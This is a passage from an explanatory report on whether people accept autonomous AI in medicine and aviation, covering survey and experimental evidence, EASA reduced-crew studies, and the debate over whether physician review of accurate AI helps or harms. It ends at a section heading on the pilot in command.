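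People who skip a doctor's visit after consulting a chatbot have not necessarily accepted autonomous medical AI, because they still decide whether to follow its advice and can see a doctor later. Among the recent users in the West Health survey, a third distrusted the accuracy of AI health information and only 4% strongly trusted it. Users most often asked about nutrition or exercise and about physical symptoms, and many such questions would never have led to an appointment.

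Patients' behavior in a clinic is even weaker evidence of acceptance, because many do not know when AI is involved. In *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare*, Yam, Pasquini and Kikuchi (2026) found that 46% of adults were unsure whether a provider had ever used AI in their care. About 81% thought a provider should tell them if AI makes a diagnosis, and 64% wanted to know if it orders prescription refills.

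### Do cost and access explain the gap?

For someone who needs help late at night or has no insurance, the alternative to a chatbot may be no advice at all. Survey questions usually compare AI with a doctor as if both were free and immediately available. In the West Health survey, 42% of recent users wanted help outside normal hours, 27% did not want to pay for a visit and 14% could not pay. The share who could not pay was 32% in households earning less than $24,000 a year and 2% in those earning $180,000 or more. KFF found that 19% of users gave the cost of seeing a provider as a major reason for asking AI, and 18% (38% of those under 30) had no regular provider or could not get an appointment.

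Still, cost is not the main reason people use AI for health. In KFF's poll, 65% of users said getting quick advice was a major reason, more than three times the share who cited cost. People without insurance were no more likely than others to ask AI about physical health, and Kikuchi and colleagues found that upper-income adults were among the most likely to use it. But 30% of uninsured adults had asked AI about mental health, compared with 14% of insured adults. Uninsured people tend to be younger, which may account for some of that gap.

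Cost may matter more to people who skip a doctor's visit, but the published results don't report their reasons separately from those of other users. Few users seem to turn to AI because they think its information is as reliable as a provider's, since only 18% of those KFF surveyed gave this as a major reason.

Some people like using AI partly because no doctor is involved. In the West Health survey, 18% of recent users had turned to AI because they were too embarrassed to talk to a person, and 21% because a provider had dismissed or ignored them. Cheaper appointments would probably not persuade all of them to return to a doctor.

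## Why do people want a human there, and what changes their minds?

Most people want a pilot or physician involved. Choice experiments can show how much this matters to them compared with a more accurate machine or a regulator's approval, which asking about human involvement alone cannot do. Researchers describe imaginary services, vary several features at random and ask people which service they would choose. For *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment of this kind with 3,000 US adults, mostly in December 2024.

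### What a clinician is worth to patients

Participants imagined visiting a clinic with a rash that might be dry skin, psoriasis or scabies. A booth would photograph the rash, and an AI would give an initial diagnosis. Each participant saw six pairs of visits and chose one from each pair, for a total of 12 visits per person and 36,000 overall. Every visit used AI and cost the same. Six features varied: whether a clinician was present, how well the AI performed, what data its developers had trained it on, and whether the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the Mayo Clinic and the local hospital had each approved it.

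In real life, a clinic with a physician on hand may also have better software, so it is hard to tell which one attracts patients. The experiment varied these features independently, so visits with a clinician had, on average, the same quality of AI and the same approvals as visits without one. If people chose visits with a clinician more often, the reason must have been the clinician or chance.

Participants chose one visit from each pair, and were 18.4 percentage points more likely to choose a visit if a clinician was present. Since they chose half of all visits, this gap means they chose about 59% of the visits with a clinician and 41% of those without. The paper's wording, "18.4% more likely", therefore understates the difference.

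| Feature of the visit | Compared with | Change in the chance of being chosen, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician present | No clinician | +18.4 |
| AI about as good as a general practitioner | AI worse than a general practitioner | +19.1 |
| AI about as good as a specialist | AI worse than a general practitioner | +24.8 |
| AI better than a specialist | AI worse than a general practitioner | +32.5 |
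| AI trained on data representative of the US population | No information about the data | +11.9 |
| FDA approval | No FDA approval | +11.1 |
| Mayo Clinic certification | No Mayo Clinic certification | +11.1 |
| Local hospital certification | No local certification | +7.8 |

According to the University of Michigan's press release on the experiment, *Patients willing to accept AI as long as doctor is nearby*, accuracy outweighed every other feature, but that depends on the starting point. The 32.5-point gain is over an AI that is worse than a general practitioner, which few clinics would knowingly use. If the AI is already as good as a general practitioner, making it better than a specialist adds only 13.4 points, less than a clinician adds.

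Suppose one clinic offers a specialist-level AI and no clinician, while another offers a clinician and an AI at the level of a general practitioner. The first clinic scores 24.8 points for its AI. The second scores 37.5, with 19.1 for its AI and 18.4 for the clinician, so it leads by 12.7 points. If the second clinic's AI were worse than a general practitioner, it would score only the clinician's 18.4 points and trail by 6.4.

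This arithmetic assumes that a clinician adds the same amount whatever the AI is like, and the experiment cannot confirm that. Bracic and colleagues averaged each effect over all the other features, and they warn that the averages don't show the effects of particular combinations. A clinician might add 30 points beside the worst AI and only 8 beside the best, and the average could still be 18.4. The effects also cannot all add up in full. People would choose each of two identical visits half the time, so improving one could raise its share by at most 50 points, but the largest effects of the six features sum to almost 93. Because the results are averages, they also cannot show that people accept AI only when a doctor is nearby, so they do not support the press release's title.

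The experiment also doesn't show what participants thought the clinician was there to do. The descriptions mentioned a clinician "present during the visit" but not anyone checking the diagnosis. Bracic and colleagues meant this to represent oversight, but some participants may have wanted someone to explain the result or prescribe a cream. Even in visits with no clinician, a medical professional showed the patient to the booth, so no participant was asked to imagine a visit without any staff.

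### The fear of being treated as an average patient

One explanation for resistance to medical AI is that people think a machine will overlook what is unusual about them. Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2019), in *Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence*, call this "uniqueness neglect". They offered about 200 business students a free health assessment. When a human would carry it out, 40% signed up, compared with 26% when an equally accurate computer would do it. Because the offer was real, the result is more persuasive than survey answers. But with only about 100 students in each group, the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 27 percentage points.

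The sign-ups show a preference but not the reason for it, so the evidence for uniqueness neglect comes from later experiments in the series. Longoni and colleagues found that people who saw themselves as more unique resisted AI more. The resistance disappeared when the researchers described the AI's care as personalised, when the care was for someone else, or when the AI only supported a human's decision. Describing the care as personalised gives the best evidence of the three, because it directly altered the suspected cause. The finding on care for someone else also fits, if people think their own case is more unusual than other people's.

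A doctor's involvement does not always remove the worry. Schaffernak, Cecil and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*, asked 489 people in Germany to imagine four visits to an eye doctor, who always made the final decision. Some read that an AI highlighted features in the images, and others read that it also suggested a diagnosis. The second group trusted the decisions less (5.00 versus 5.37 on a seven-point scale) and felt more strongly that their individual case was being neglected. In a second experiment with 570 people, these differences disappeared if the doctor examined the images before seeing the AI's output. Participants wrote that a mistaken AI could bias the doctor. The differences were small, and people were about equally willing to follow the advice in either case.

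Whether the doctor or the AI decided first also mattered in *Public Perceptions of AI in Medicine and Implications for Future Medical Education* (Kirchberger, 2026), a survey of 524 US adults. For a complex diagnosis, 27% put most trust in a doctor who decides first and then consults AI, but only 8% in an AI whose diagnosis a doctor then reviews. Most (63%) chose a doctor who uses no AI. Far fewer hospital patients in the 43-country study chose a doctor without AI, perhaps because they were asked to assume the AI was about as accurate as doctors.

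People may also resist AI because they do not understand how it decides. In *Understanding, explaining, and utilizing medical artificial intelligence*, Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge (2021) found that people see algorithms as hard to understand but overestimate how well they understand doctors' decisions. For example, a patient may object that nobody can see how an AI recognises a melanoma, even if they could not explain how a dermatologist does it.

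Uniqueness neglect, the concern that AI will overlook what is distinctive about a person's case, is only a conjecture in aviation. It doesn't apply easily there because everyone on a flight needs the same safe landing. The closest equivalent is the fear that software will mishandle an unusual emergency. Nearly all the Kingston pilots held that view, but passengers may have other reasons for wanting a human pilot.

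### Machine errors and someone to hold responsible

People may also judge a machine's mistakes more harshly than a human's. The psychologists Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey named this reaction "algorithm aversion" in a paper on people who avoid algorithms after seeing them err. This is an extrapolation, but if passengers react the same way, one well-publicised crash could undo the trust built by years of safe pilotless flights.

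*Attitudes Toward AI Usage in Patient Health Care* (Kühne, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 3,030 people in Germany read descriptions of hospital AI that randomly varied its error rate, independence, cost and transparency. For diagnosis, support on a seven-point scale was 0.78 points lower if the AI made more mistakes than doctors, and 0.70 points higher if it made fewer, than if it made the same number. Extra errors therefore lowered support only slightly more than fewer errors raised it. This is indirect evidence about algorithm aversion, which concerns how people react after seeing a machine make a mistake, because the participants only read about error rates.

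Kühne and colleagues conclude that the AI's independence matters comparatively little. Support fell by 0.41 if the AI made decisions by itself and told patients directly. It fell by 0.86, the largest effect for diagnosis, if doctors could not trace the AI's reasoning and nobody monitored it. The researchers count this as a lack of transparency, but monitoring is also a form of human involvement, so people may care more about whether someone monitors the AI than about who makes the decision.

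People may also want someone to answer for mistakes. The Michael Dukakis Institute's *For Patients to Trust Medical AI, They Need to Understand It* lists as one reason for distrust that people feel they cannot hold AI accountable as they would a person. In a Danish experiment that Kühne and colleagues describe, about 1,000 adults chose between hospitals that used AI. Their choices depended most on whether physicians were ultimately responsible for diagnosis and treatment planning, more than on whether the system was explainable.

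That result fits the accountability explanation but does not establish it. A physician who is responsible for a treatment plan normally makes the plan too, so participants may have wanted the physician's judgement more than someone to blame. An experiment could separate the two by leaving the machine in charge and varying who compensates patients for its errors. (Whom people actually blame after an accident is a separate matter, which researchers have studied with mock jurors.)

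*Constructs Influencing Patient Perceptions of Use of AI in Medical Imaging Analysis* (Kuppanda, Janda and Caffery, 2026) reviewed 59 studies, 48 of which reported that patients wanted a human involved. Studies often discussed this preference alongside accountability, and accuracy did not override it. The count does not measure how strong the preference was. The review also excluded AI that patients use directly, such as chatbots, so its evidence comes mainly from settings where people already expect a clinician.

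The idea that passengers want a human pilot so that someone is accountable is more of a conjecture. Accountability may also be a weaker motive on an aircraft than in a hospital, because a crash that kills the passengers usually kills the pilots as well.

### A pilot who shares the risk

That same fact may reassure people during the flight. A pilot on board will probably die if the aircraft crashes, so has a reason to be careful that a remote supervisor lacks. The Indian and American participants who strongly opposed moving both pilots to the ground may have been thinking of this. But a pilot on the ground also depends on a data link and cannot feel the aircraft shake or smell smoke, so we can't tell from the participants' answers which of these disadvantages concerned them.

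Shared fate probably does not fully explain why people want a human on board. In an earlier experiment, having a flight attendant on board made no difference to participants, even though the attendant would die in the same crash. Shared fate may make a qualified pilot more reassuring, but this is still conjecture.

There is better evidence that passengers want a pilot who is paying attention. Wynns and Amir (2024), in *From Fear to Trust*, asked people how safe they would feel in an airliner landing at night in fog. In two experiments with 2,431 people in total, participants felt less safe when the autopilot was in use, even though autopilots have proven safety advantages in fog and darkness. In a further experiment with 1,208 people, describing the pilot and autopilot as a team made participants feel safer, apparently because they pictured an active pilot and worried less about an inattentive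 one. Wynns and Amir studied reactions to how much the autopilot does, and did not ask anyone to imagine an empty cockpit.

### What makes people more willing

Proof that the machine performs well has the largest effect in both sectors. A hypothetical safety record more than tripled the share of Kingston passengers willing to board a pilotless aircraft. In medicine, researchers have disagreed about whether good performance can overcome the preference for a human. Rowe's *Despite diagnostic advances, patients still wary of AI* quotes Longoni and Morewedge, who wrote that patients preferred a human even at a greater risk of a wrong diagnosis or a surgical complication.

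*Patients prefer artificial intelligence to a human provider, provided the AI is better* (Pezzo and Beckstead, 2020) reanalysed three of the experiments behind that claim, on skin cancer screening, emergency triage and pacemaker surgery. On average, participants preferred the AI in all six comparisons where it performed better than a human. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant no preference and higher numbers favoured the AI, the average ratings were 4.64, 4.75 and 5.25 when the AI was slightly better, and 5.97, 5.54 and 5.48 when it was much better.

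In their reply, *Resistance to medical artificial intelligence is an attribute in a compensatory decision process*, Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2020) denied having claimed that people always prefer a human. They described being an AI as a drawback that better accuracy or a lower price can outweigh. Their data support this milder claim, but not the sentence that Rowe quotes. Participants still favoured a superior AI less strongly than an equally superior human.

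Official approval also helps. In the experiment by Bracic and colleagues, FDA approval and Mayo Clinic certification each had about 60% of the effect of a clinician. Certification by the local hospital had a smaller effect, although a local check is the one most likely to show whether the software works on that hospital's patients. The only evidence from aviation is what people say they want, as the Kingston pilots did. Approval may do less to persuade passengers than patients, because people probably assume a regulator has approved any airliner they board.

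Price seems to matter less than performance. In the Ipsos poll, most people refused the pilotless airline even at the largest discount. Longoni and colleagues varied the price of a medical service between $20 and $60 and found that it mattered far less than accuracy or whether the provider was human. Kühne and colleagues found that halving the cost of diagnosis hardly changed support for the AI, while doubling it cut support by 0.47 points. However, those were the hospital's costs, and patients with German health insurance would have saved little themselves. In the studies that Kuppanda and colleagues reviewed, some patients would give up human involvement for a lower cost or a shorter wait, while others would accept a higher cost or a longer wait to keep it.

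The evidence is mixed on whether familiarity makes people more accepting. The University Network's *Most Patients Trust Doctors Over AI, but Welcome Cancer-Detecting Tech* reports two US surveys in which brief exposure to AI appeared to raise trust. The exposure was a description of a tool that helps doctors detect early signs of cervical cancer, so people may have been responding to its usefulness and its supporting role rather than to familiarity with AI. Creedy reports that fewer than 10% of the people in the Ansys survey knew how much of a flight the autopilot already handles, which suggests that telling them could change some minds. But flying more often does not seem to be enough, since Wynns and Amir found that people with more experience of air travel reacted to the autopilot in much the same way as everyone else.

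Durmuşçelebi (2026) surveyed 258 people for *Passenger acceptance of AI-controlled flight operations*. People who trusted AI-flown aircraft more saw them as more useful and less risky, and perceived usefulness was the best predictor of whether they intended to fly on one. How easy the aircraft seemed to use made no difference, which makes sense because passengers don't operate it. Durmuşçelebi fitted a statistical model to the answers and did not vary trust experimentally, so the links could run the other way. People who already like the idea of flying on such an aircraft may rate it highly on everything.

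Access to a human can also make people more willing to accept AI. NYU Stern's *Patients Are Resistant to Medical AI and Prefer Human Medical Providers* reports that Longoni and colleagues found resistance disappeared when a physician gave additional input. A doctor's recommendation may help even if the AI does the work. According to University of Arizona Health Sciences' *Would you trust an AI doctor* (2023), participants trusted an AI's advice more when their own doctor supported the technology. Neither result shows that the option to contact a human would be enough. In the experiment by Longoni and colleagues, a physician made the decision with the AI's support, whereas a service that refers patients to a physician only when needed would provide one for only some cases.

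### When people prefer the machine

People can prefer an AI's medical advice when they do not know its source. Digital Health Insights' *MIT study finds patients trust AI medical advice more than doctors* (2025) describes an experiment in which 300 people rated unlabelled advice from an AI and from doctors. They found the AI's answers more trustworthy, valid and satisfying, even when those answers were wrong. But Bartsch's *Study shows people place little trust in medical advice if they suspect AI involvement* (2024) reports that people found advice less reliable and less empathetic if they believed an AI had helped to produce it, even if a doctor had helped too.

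Both results can be true if people like how AI writes but distrust advice labeled as coming from AI. That would make it harder to rely on patients as a check on autonomous medical AI, since neither the writing style nor the label is a good guide to whether the advice is right.

PsyPost's *People trust human nurses more than AI* describes an experiment in which people rated the credibility of advice about diet and chest discomfort from 1 to 5. Advice labelled as coming from a human nurse averaged 3.53, compared with 3.21 for ChatGPT and 3.13 for an AI nurse. The ratings depended more on whether the advice matched people's expectations than on who gave it, even though the surprising advice was also medically accurate.

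People prefer a human on average, but some would knowingly choose a machine. In the pricing experiment by Longoni and colleagues, participants' scores for a robotic provider averaged about −30, where a negative score means they preferred a human. The scores varied widely, with a standard deviation of 52. If they followed a bell curve, more than a quarter of participants would have preferred the robot at the same price and accuracy.

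Health may also matter, though perhaps not in a simple way. Kühne and colleagues found that people who rated their health as worse than average objected less to AI making decisions independently. That seems to conflict with the 43-country study, in which patients in very poor health were the least willing to trust AI with a vital decision. Both findings could be right, because sicker people may distrust medical AI in general yet see less difference between an AI that decides alone and one that works with a doctor.

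Longoni and colleagues expect some people to prefer an algorithm for conditions that carry a stigma, such as sexually transmitted diseases. Some recent chatbot users told West Health that they were too embarrassed to talk to a person, which fits that expectation. Talking to a machine may also be less stressful. Mayer et al. (2026) gave 163 healthy people a consultation with either a human physician or a supposed AI that a human secretly controlled. Those who saw the physician were more stressed, according to both their own ratings and the level of the stress hormone cortisol in their saliva. But participants who found the consultation more credible were also more stressed, so some of those with the "AI" may have been calmer because they took it less seriously.

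## Does a human backup make flight and treatment safer?

How well a human backup catches a machine's mistakes depends heavily on the task. On an airliner, a second pilot catches errors and takes over from a sick colleague, and researchers have not yet found equipment that does both as well. In medicine, some evidence suggests that a physician who checks a very accurate AI can make its decisions worse.

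### One pilot instead of two

The most detailed evidence on smaller airline crews comes from a study that the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre and its partners carried out for EASA, which published it in June 2025. *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) compares normal cruise flight, where two pilots are at the controls, to extended minimum-crew operations (eMCO), where one pilot sleeps for about two and a half hours while the other flies alone. The study did not cover aircraft with no pilot, so its results apply to them only indirectly.

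The team examined about 25 situations, from a routine radio call to an engine failure or a hijacking. For each, they asked what the second pilot contributes today and whether a system or procedure could provide it instead. They drew on earlier research, interviews with manufacturers, a large survey of pilots and two simulator experiments.

One hazard is that the pilot at the controls becomes incapacitated and nobody notices. In a 1971 simulation, pilots took 90 seconds on average to notice that a colleague was subtly incapacitated, and sometimes took four minutes. Rutten and colleagues found no instrument that could match a colleague at noticing incapacitation. A camera may detect closed eyes, but a co-pilot can also notice sweating or a strange input and ask what is wrong. A flight attendant could look in every 15 minutes, but would usually notice later than a co-pilot, and some cargo flights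 have no cabin crew.

Drowsiness is a more ordinary problem. For the *Ancillary Report on Task 4 “Duration of sleep inertia”* (Rutten, Fischer and colleagues, 2025), five crews flew a simulated Airbus A320 while one pilot slept in the cockpit. Four of the five pilots left in charge reported high fatigue. But the crews had arrived at three in the morning after less than four hours' sleep on average, and the pilots in charge could not have coffee or snacks. Many real flights would be less tiring, although some long-haul crews fly through the night.

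The same experiment tested sleep inertia, the grogginess that follows waking and can last up to 35 minutes. In three crews, the researchers had the sleeping pilot woken early and started an engine fire about four minutes later. These crews took 1.0 minute on average to press the fire button, compared with 0.9 minutes for two crews whose second pilot had been awake for about an hour. But one of the three woken pilots did not feel fit to help, so the captain had to do both jobs.

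Those similar times are weak evidence that grogginess is harmless. The researchers wanted ten crews to fly both versions, but could recruit only five for one flight each, which was too few for a statistical test. They also announced an airport closure before the fire, so that the second pilot would already be awake when the fire started. A fire that begins while the second pilot is asleep would be harder to handle.

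Some emergencies leave a sleeping pilot almost no time to wake up. If an aircraft suddenly loses cabin pressure at 35,000 feet, people typically have 15 to 30 seconds before they can no longer act effectively. In that time, the pilot would have to wake, understand what had happened and put on an oxygen mask.

A lone pilot also has nobody to check their decisions. In the other experiment, which used an Airbus A350 simulator, one pilot dealing with a sick passenger chose the wrong airport for a diversion. The crew corrected the mistake only after the second pilot returned. Software can check some predictable tasks, but Rutten et al. found no substitute for a colleague who questions a decision. Pilots can check their own work, but the misunderstanding that caused an error may also keep them from noticing it.

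While one pilot rested, the other's workload was comfortable in normal cruise but could become high during a complicated failure. Pilots who expected trouble and called the resting pilot back early had less to cope with than those who waited. Yet after the A320 experiment, pilots told Rutten and colleagues that they had hesitated to end the rest period, even though they knew an airport closure was a reason to do so.

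Healthy pilots use the toilet about every two hours on average, which is less than the planned rest period. A pilot who cannot wait would leave someone who has just woken up in control of the aircraft.

### What the result does and does not prove

Rutten and colleagues concluded that extended minimum-crew operations (eMCO) cannot currently be shown to be as safe as a normal flight. EASA adds that this conclusion applies to current cockpit designs and within the limits of the research.

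This does not prove that eMCO is less safe. Manufacturers had not given the researchers details of the systems they were developing to brief a returning pilot or detect incapacitation, so they could not assess how well those systems would work. The researchers also could not say whether extra sleep would make pilots more alert for the landing. To some extent, eMCO extends a risk that airlines already take when two-pilot crews use "controlled rest", in which one pilot naps for up to 45 minutes while the other flies.

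Still, it makes sense to ask for evidence from those who want to remove a safeguard. Airline accidents are so rare that a change could double the risk and go unnoticed for years. If EASA allowed eMCO first and waited for accident figures, it might discover an increased risk only after several crashes.

EASA wants new "smart cockpit" technology proven on two-pilot flights before it considers smaller crews. The technology would reduce workload, monitor the pilots' alertness and detect incapacitation. AIN's *EASA pauses its single pilot operations research* (2025) reported that single-pilot airliners would also have to wait for more research and new technology.

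EASA has delayed its work on rules for safely introducing eMCO. In January 2025 it moved its target from 2027 to 2030, according to Mexico Business News' *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030*. The 2026 edition of EASA's *European Plan for Aviation Safety (EPAS)* lists the task as on hold, and the task's title now refers to smart cockpits instead of smaller crews.

### The arithmetic of a second pilot

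If two pilots fail independently, the chance that both fail is the product of their separate chances. When those chances are small, the product is much smaller than either, so a second pilot can help a lot.

Rutten, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck (2025), in *Report on the preliminary safety risk identification for SiPOs*, put the probability that a pilot aged 55 to 65 becomes suddenly and completely incapacitated at around one in a million, without giving a unit of time. We can treat this as a rate per hour of flight for illustration only, because they also cite a much lower rate for US airline pilots.

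On a ten-hour flight, each pilot would then have about a 1 in 100,000 chance of becoming incapacitated. If airlines made a million such flights a year with one pilot, about ten a year would lose their only pilot. With two pilots whose risks were independent, the chance of losing both on a flight would be 1 in 100,000 multiplied by itself, or 1 in 10 billion. At a million flights a year, that would happen about once in 10,000 years.

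Real pilots' risks are not fully independent, because the pilots breathe the same air and may eat the same food. Suppose that fumes, food poisoning or some other shared cause disables both pilots on 1 in 10 million flights. Airlines would then have a flight with both pilots disabled about once in ten years, a thousand times as often as the first calculation suggests. That would still be 100 times rarer than losing the only pilot on a single-pilot flight. But adding a third pilot to the same cockpit would hardly help, because the same fumes would disable all three.

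Fatigue is probably a more important shared cause, since both pilots have worked the same night. In the survey for the EASA study, pilots reported noticing subtle incapacitation in a colleague about twice per 1,000 flight hours, which is about 2,000 times the rate of sudden collapse assumed above. The survey did not define the term, and many of the reports were probably of ordinary tiredness. Even so, they suggest that a second pilot is useful much more often for noticing a drowsy colleague than for replacing an unconscious one.

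eMCO also loses the most protection here. Suppose a pilot who is meant to be awake has a 1 in 100 chance of nodding off during a rest period. If two pilots were both on duty and their chances were independent, both would nod off 1 time in 10,000. When one is already asleep in the bunk, the chance that nobody is awake rises to 1 in 100.

Machines can also share causes of failure. A backup computer running the same software as the main one may make the same mistake, and false satellite navigation signals can mislead every system that relies on them. Human errors have different causes, so a human backup can catch some of these failures, for example by noticing that the position on the screen does not match the coastline.

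Accident records partly support the arithmetic. The companion report by Rutten and colleagues cites US data from 1980 to 1989, in which airline pilots became incapacitated on 51 scheduled flights and the other pilot recovered the aircraft every time. On charter and similar flights, there were 32 such cases and 32 deaths, all in single-pilot operations. The comparison probably exaggerates the benefit of a second pilot, because charter aircraft were often smaller and less automated, and a lone pilot who felt faint, recovered and landed may never have reported it.

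### When the machine is the backup

A machine can also be the backup for a human. The US avionics company Garmin makes Autoland, an emergency system for small aircraft. A passenger can start it with a button, or it can start by itself if the pilot seems unable to fly. It then chooses a runway, announces the emergency by radio, lands the aircraft and stops the engines.

Autoland was first used in a real emergency in December 2025, when it landed a King Air turboprop near Denver after the cabin lost pressure. The aircraft's operator said the two pilots on board were still able to fly but chose to leave the system on. The landing showed that Autoland works outside tests, but it was not a rescue of people without a pilot.

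A backup system can save lives even if it is much less reliable than a pilot. Suppose Autoland failed in 1 of every 10 emergencies. On the ten-hour flight above, the pilot had a 1 in 100,000 chance of becoming incapacitated, so the chance that both pilot and system would fail is 1 in a million. An airliner that flew itself with the same failure rate would crash on about one flight in ten. Success as an emergency backup is therefore weak evidence that a system could replace the crew.

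Even with a pilot aboard, a single-pilot airliner would need nearly full automation. If the pilot collapses just after take-off, the aircraft has to detect this almost at once, then fly to an airport and land. Rutten and colleagues conclude that such an aircraft must be able to fly itself, and that the pilot would add value by making decisions about unforeseen events. A ground operator could help, but only if the data link works and the operator is still alert enough to respond after hours of watching uneventful flights.

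### Physician, AI or both

Medical researchers can compare humans, machines and teams of the two more directly than aviation researchers can, because they can give all three the same cases. In August 2026, the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors used such comparisons to argue in the medical journal *JAMA* that autonomous AI may soon provide better care than physicians, even those who use AI. Their argument covers cognitive tasks such as diagnosis and choosing tests, not surgery. In a passage that epocrates quotes, they call this prospect "unsettling" but say it "seems probable".

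Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) describes the studies behind the argument:

| AI system | Test | AI | Physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's AMIE | Taking a medical history in 159 simulated consultations | 85% favourable ratings | 50% |
| OpenAI's o3 | Naming the correct diagnosis first in complex real cases | 60% of 377 cases | 15.9% of a subset of 302 |
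| Microsoft's AI Diagnostic Orchestrator | Diagnosing 56 difficult cases on a budget | About four times as many correct, at 19.1% lower cost | – |
| A voice assistant | Time for patients with type 2 diabetes to reach the best insulin dose | 15 days (median) | More than 56 days |

The gaps are large, and most of the research that Emanuel and colleagues draw on predates the newest models. But most of these tests left out parts of a physician's job. In the Microsoft study, for example, physicians could not consult colleagues, textbooks or the internet. Only the insulin trial measured how treatment went for real patients, and its program, which could talk to patients every day, may have done better partly because it adjusted doses more often.

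Meyer (2026) reports in *AI Outperforms ER Doctors in Diagnostic Cases, Study Points to Collaborative Care* that a language model matched or exceeded doctors on diagnosis, triage and next steps in a *Science* study using real emergency department data. The researchers said this did not mean AI was ready to replace doctors. According to Seampoint's *The AI-Beats-Doctors Study Didn't Measure ER Medicine*, the emergency experiment used written records from 76 past cases, so neither the AI nor the doctors had to decide what to ask a patient or notice that someone in the waiting room looked worse.

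These studies mainly compare AI with physicians, so they cannot show whether a physician improves the AI's decisions. Emanuel and colleagues rely on two reviews to answer that question. A 2024 analysis of 106 experiments, at least 20 of them in medicine, found that working together improved results when humans were better than the AI, but adding a human when the AI was better made results worse than leaving the AI alone. A 2025 review of 52 clinical studies found that teams of physicians and AI did not outperform AI alone.

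The clinical review supports a weaker claim than the essay makes. If a team does no better than AI alone, the physician may be adding nothing, but is not necessarily doing harm. The evidence of harm comes mostly from the larger analysis, and most of its experiments were probably not medical. Emanuel and colleagues also compare medicine to chess, where computers eventually beat even human-computer teams. But a chess program has complete information about the board, while a medical AI may lack information about a symptom or medicine that the patient forgot to mention.

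In January 2026, Gommers and colleagues published results from a Swedish mammography trial of about 106,000 women. Radiologists using AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists without AI. This is strong evidence that AI can help radiologists, but the trial did not test AI alone, so it provides no direct evidence about removing them.

### How a check can make results worse

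A physician who reviews an AI's decisions can correct its errors, but can also overrule it when it is right. The balance depends on how accurate the AI is. As a hypothetical example, suppose that a physician corrects half of the AI's errors and wrongly overrules 5% of its correct decisions. In 1,000 cases, the results would be:

| Correct decisions by AI alone | Errors the physician corrects | Correct decisions the physician spoils | Correct decisions after review |
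|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 100 | 40 | 860 |
| 900 | 50 | 45 | 905 |
| 980 | 10 | 49 | 941 |

The same physician adds 60 correct decisions when the AI is right 80% of the time, and loses 39 when it is right 98% of the time. The physician is equally skilled in both cases, but the more accurate AI leaves fewer errors to correct and more correct decisions that the physician might wrongly change. This is probably the best explanation of Emanuel's prediction in *Ezekiel Emanuel*, an interview with Southwick (2026), that human oversight could do more damage as models improve.

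According to Medical Economics, about three-quarters of studies on trust in algorithms find that people distrust them, even after hearing that an algorithm is more accurate. This distrust is strongest among highly trained experts, including physicians. Physicians might still learn to trust the AI and overrule it less often, which would reduce the damage.

The table also gives every error equal weight. Suppose the ten errors the physician corrects in the last row include two missed heart attacks, while most of the 49 decisions the physician spoils lead only to an unnecessary blood test. Patients could then be better off with the physician, even though the number of correct decisions falls. A study that counts only correct diagnoses would not show this, so the case for removing physicians needs evidence on deaths and serious harm.

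Emanuel and colleagues acknowledge that most of their evidence comes from simulated cases, that AI can still behave unpredictably, and that physicians matched or beat AI in a few recent studies. Two of the four authors also have financial interests, as Neal Khosla runs the health company Curai Health and Vinod Khosla has invested in Curai and OpenAI. These interests are a reason to check the authors' choice of studies carefully, but they do not make the studies' results wrong.

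The AMA rejected the conclusion. In *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (Axios, 2026), its chief executive, John Whyte, said that "physicians have to be in the loop" and asked whether anyone with chest pain would want an AI to treat them in an emergency room. Judging by the surveys, most people probably would not. But that preference is not evidence against the claim that patients might do better without the physician's review.

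*Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026), which predates the essay, makes a stronger objection. It accepts that AI alone can outperform humans who use the same AI on complex reasoning tasks, but notes that these tasks do not cover the breadth or depth of clinical practice. AI could therefore be better at diagnosis and still be unable to run a clinic.

### Over-reliance, rubber-stamping and loss of skill

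Physicians can also trust an AI too much. In Health Populi's *Dr. Wachter Bets on A Giant Leap for AI in Health Care* (2026), the physician Robert Wachter recalls a question from the legal scholar Michelle Mello about an AI that is right 20 times in a row and then goes wrong. Such a run is weak evidence that the next answer is safe, because an AI that is wrong in 1 case out of 50 will still get 20 in a row right about two-thirds of the time.

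Over-reliance becomes rubber-stamping when the reviewer approves results without really examining them. In the table above, a physician who approved everything would neither correct the AI's errors nor overturn its correct decisions, so the results would be the same as for AI alone. But patients would wait longer and might wrongly believe that a doctor had checked their case.

Agreeing with the AI can also be easier than disagreeing. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon and colleagues, 2026) describes a doctor who thinks a lump in the thyroid is a harmless cyst, while an AI tool flags it as probably cancerous. If the doctor agrees with the tool, the patient may have an unnecessary procedure. A doctor who overrules it has to document the reasons and reassure the patient, who could be harmed if the tool was right. The paper concludes that a clinician in the loop is not a reliable failsafe.

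The human backup may also get worse over time. Pilots who rarely fly by hand can lose the skill, and researchers have found signs of a similar loss among endoscopists who had used AI during colonoscopies. If physicians make fewer diagnoses themselves, they may become less able to spot the AI's errors. Studies of physicians who trained before these tools existed could therefore overestimate how good a backup the next generation will be. Escalating only the difficult cases to physicians could add to the problem, because they would have had less practice on easy ones.

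A physician's check is more independent if they record their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's. They cannot then copy its mistake, and doing the work themselves should help them keep their skills. But this saves the physician little time, and saving time is often the reason for using AI. The clinic also has to decide what to do when the two diagnoses disagree. If the AI is usually right, always siding with the physician would bring back the problem in the table.

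## Does the law allow an aircraft to carry passengers with no pilot on board?

Airlines in the United States and the European Union may not carry passengers without pilots on board. China has gone furthest towards allowing it. Its regulator has certified the EH216-S, a two-seat aircraft made by EHang with no pilot or controls in the cabin, and has authorised two companies to fly people in it. But in August 2026 those companies were still waiting for approval to sell tickets to the public.

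Aviation law lets an autopilot fly most of a route but requires a person to be in charge of the flight. An aircraft with no pilot on board therefore needs either someone on the ground who can take on that duty or new rules that give it to a company.

### The pilot in command

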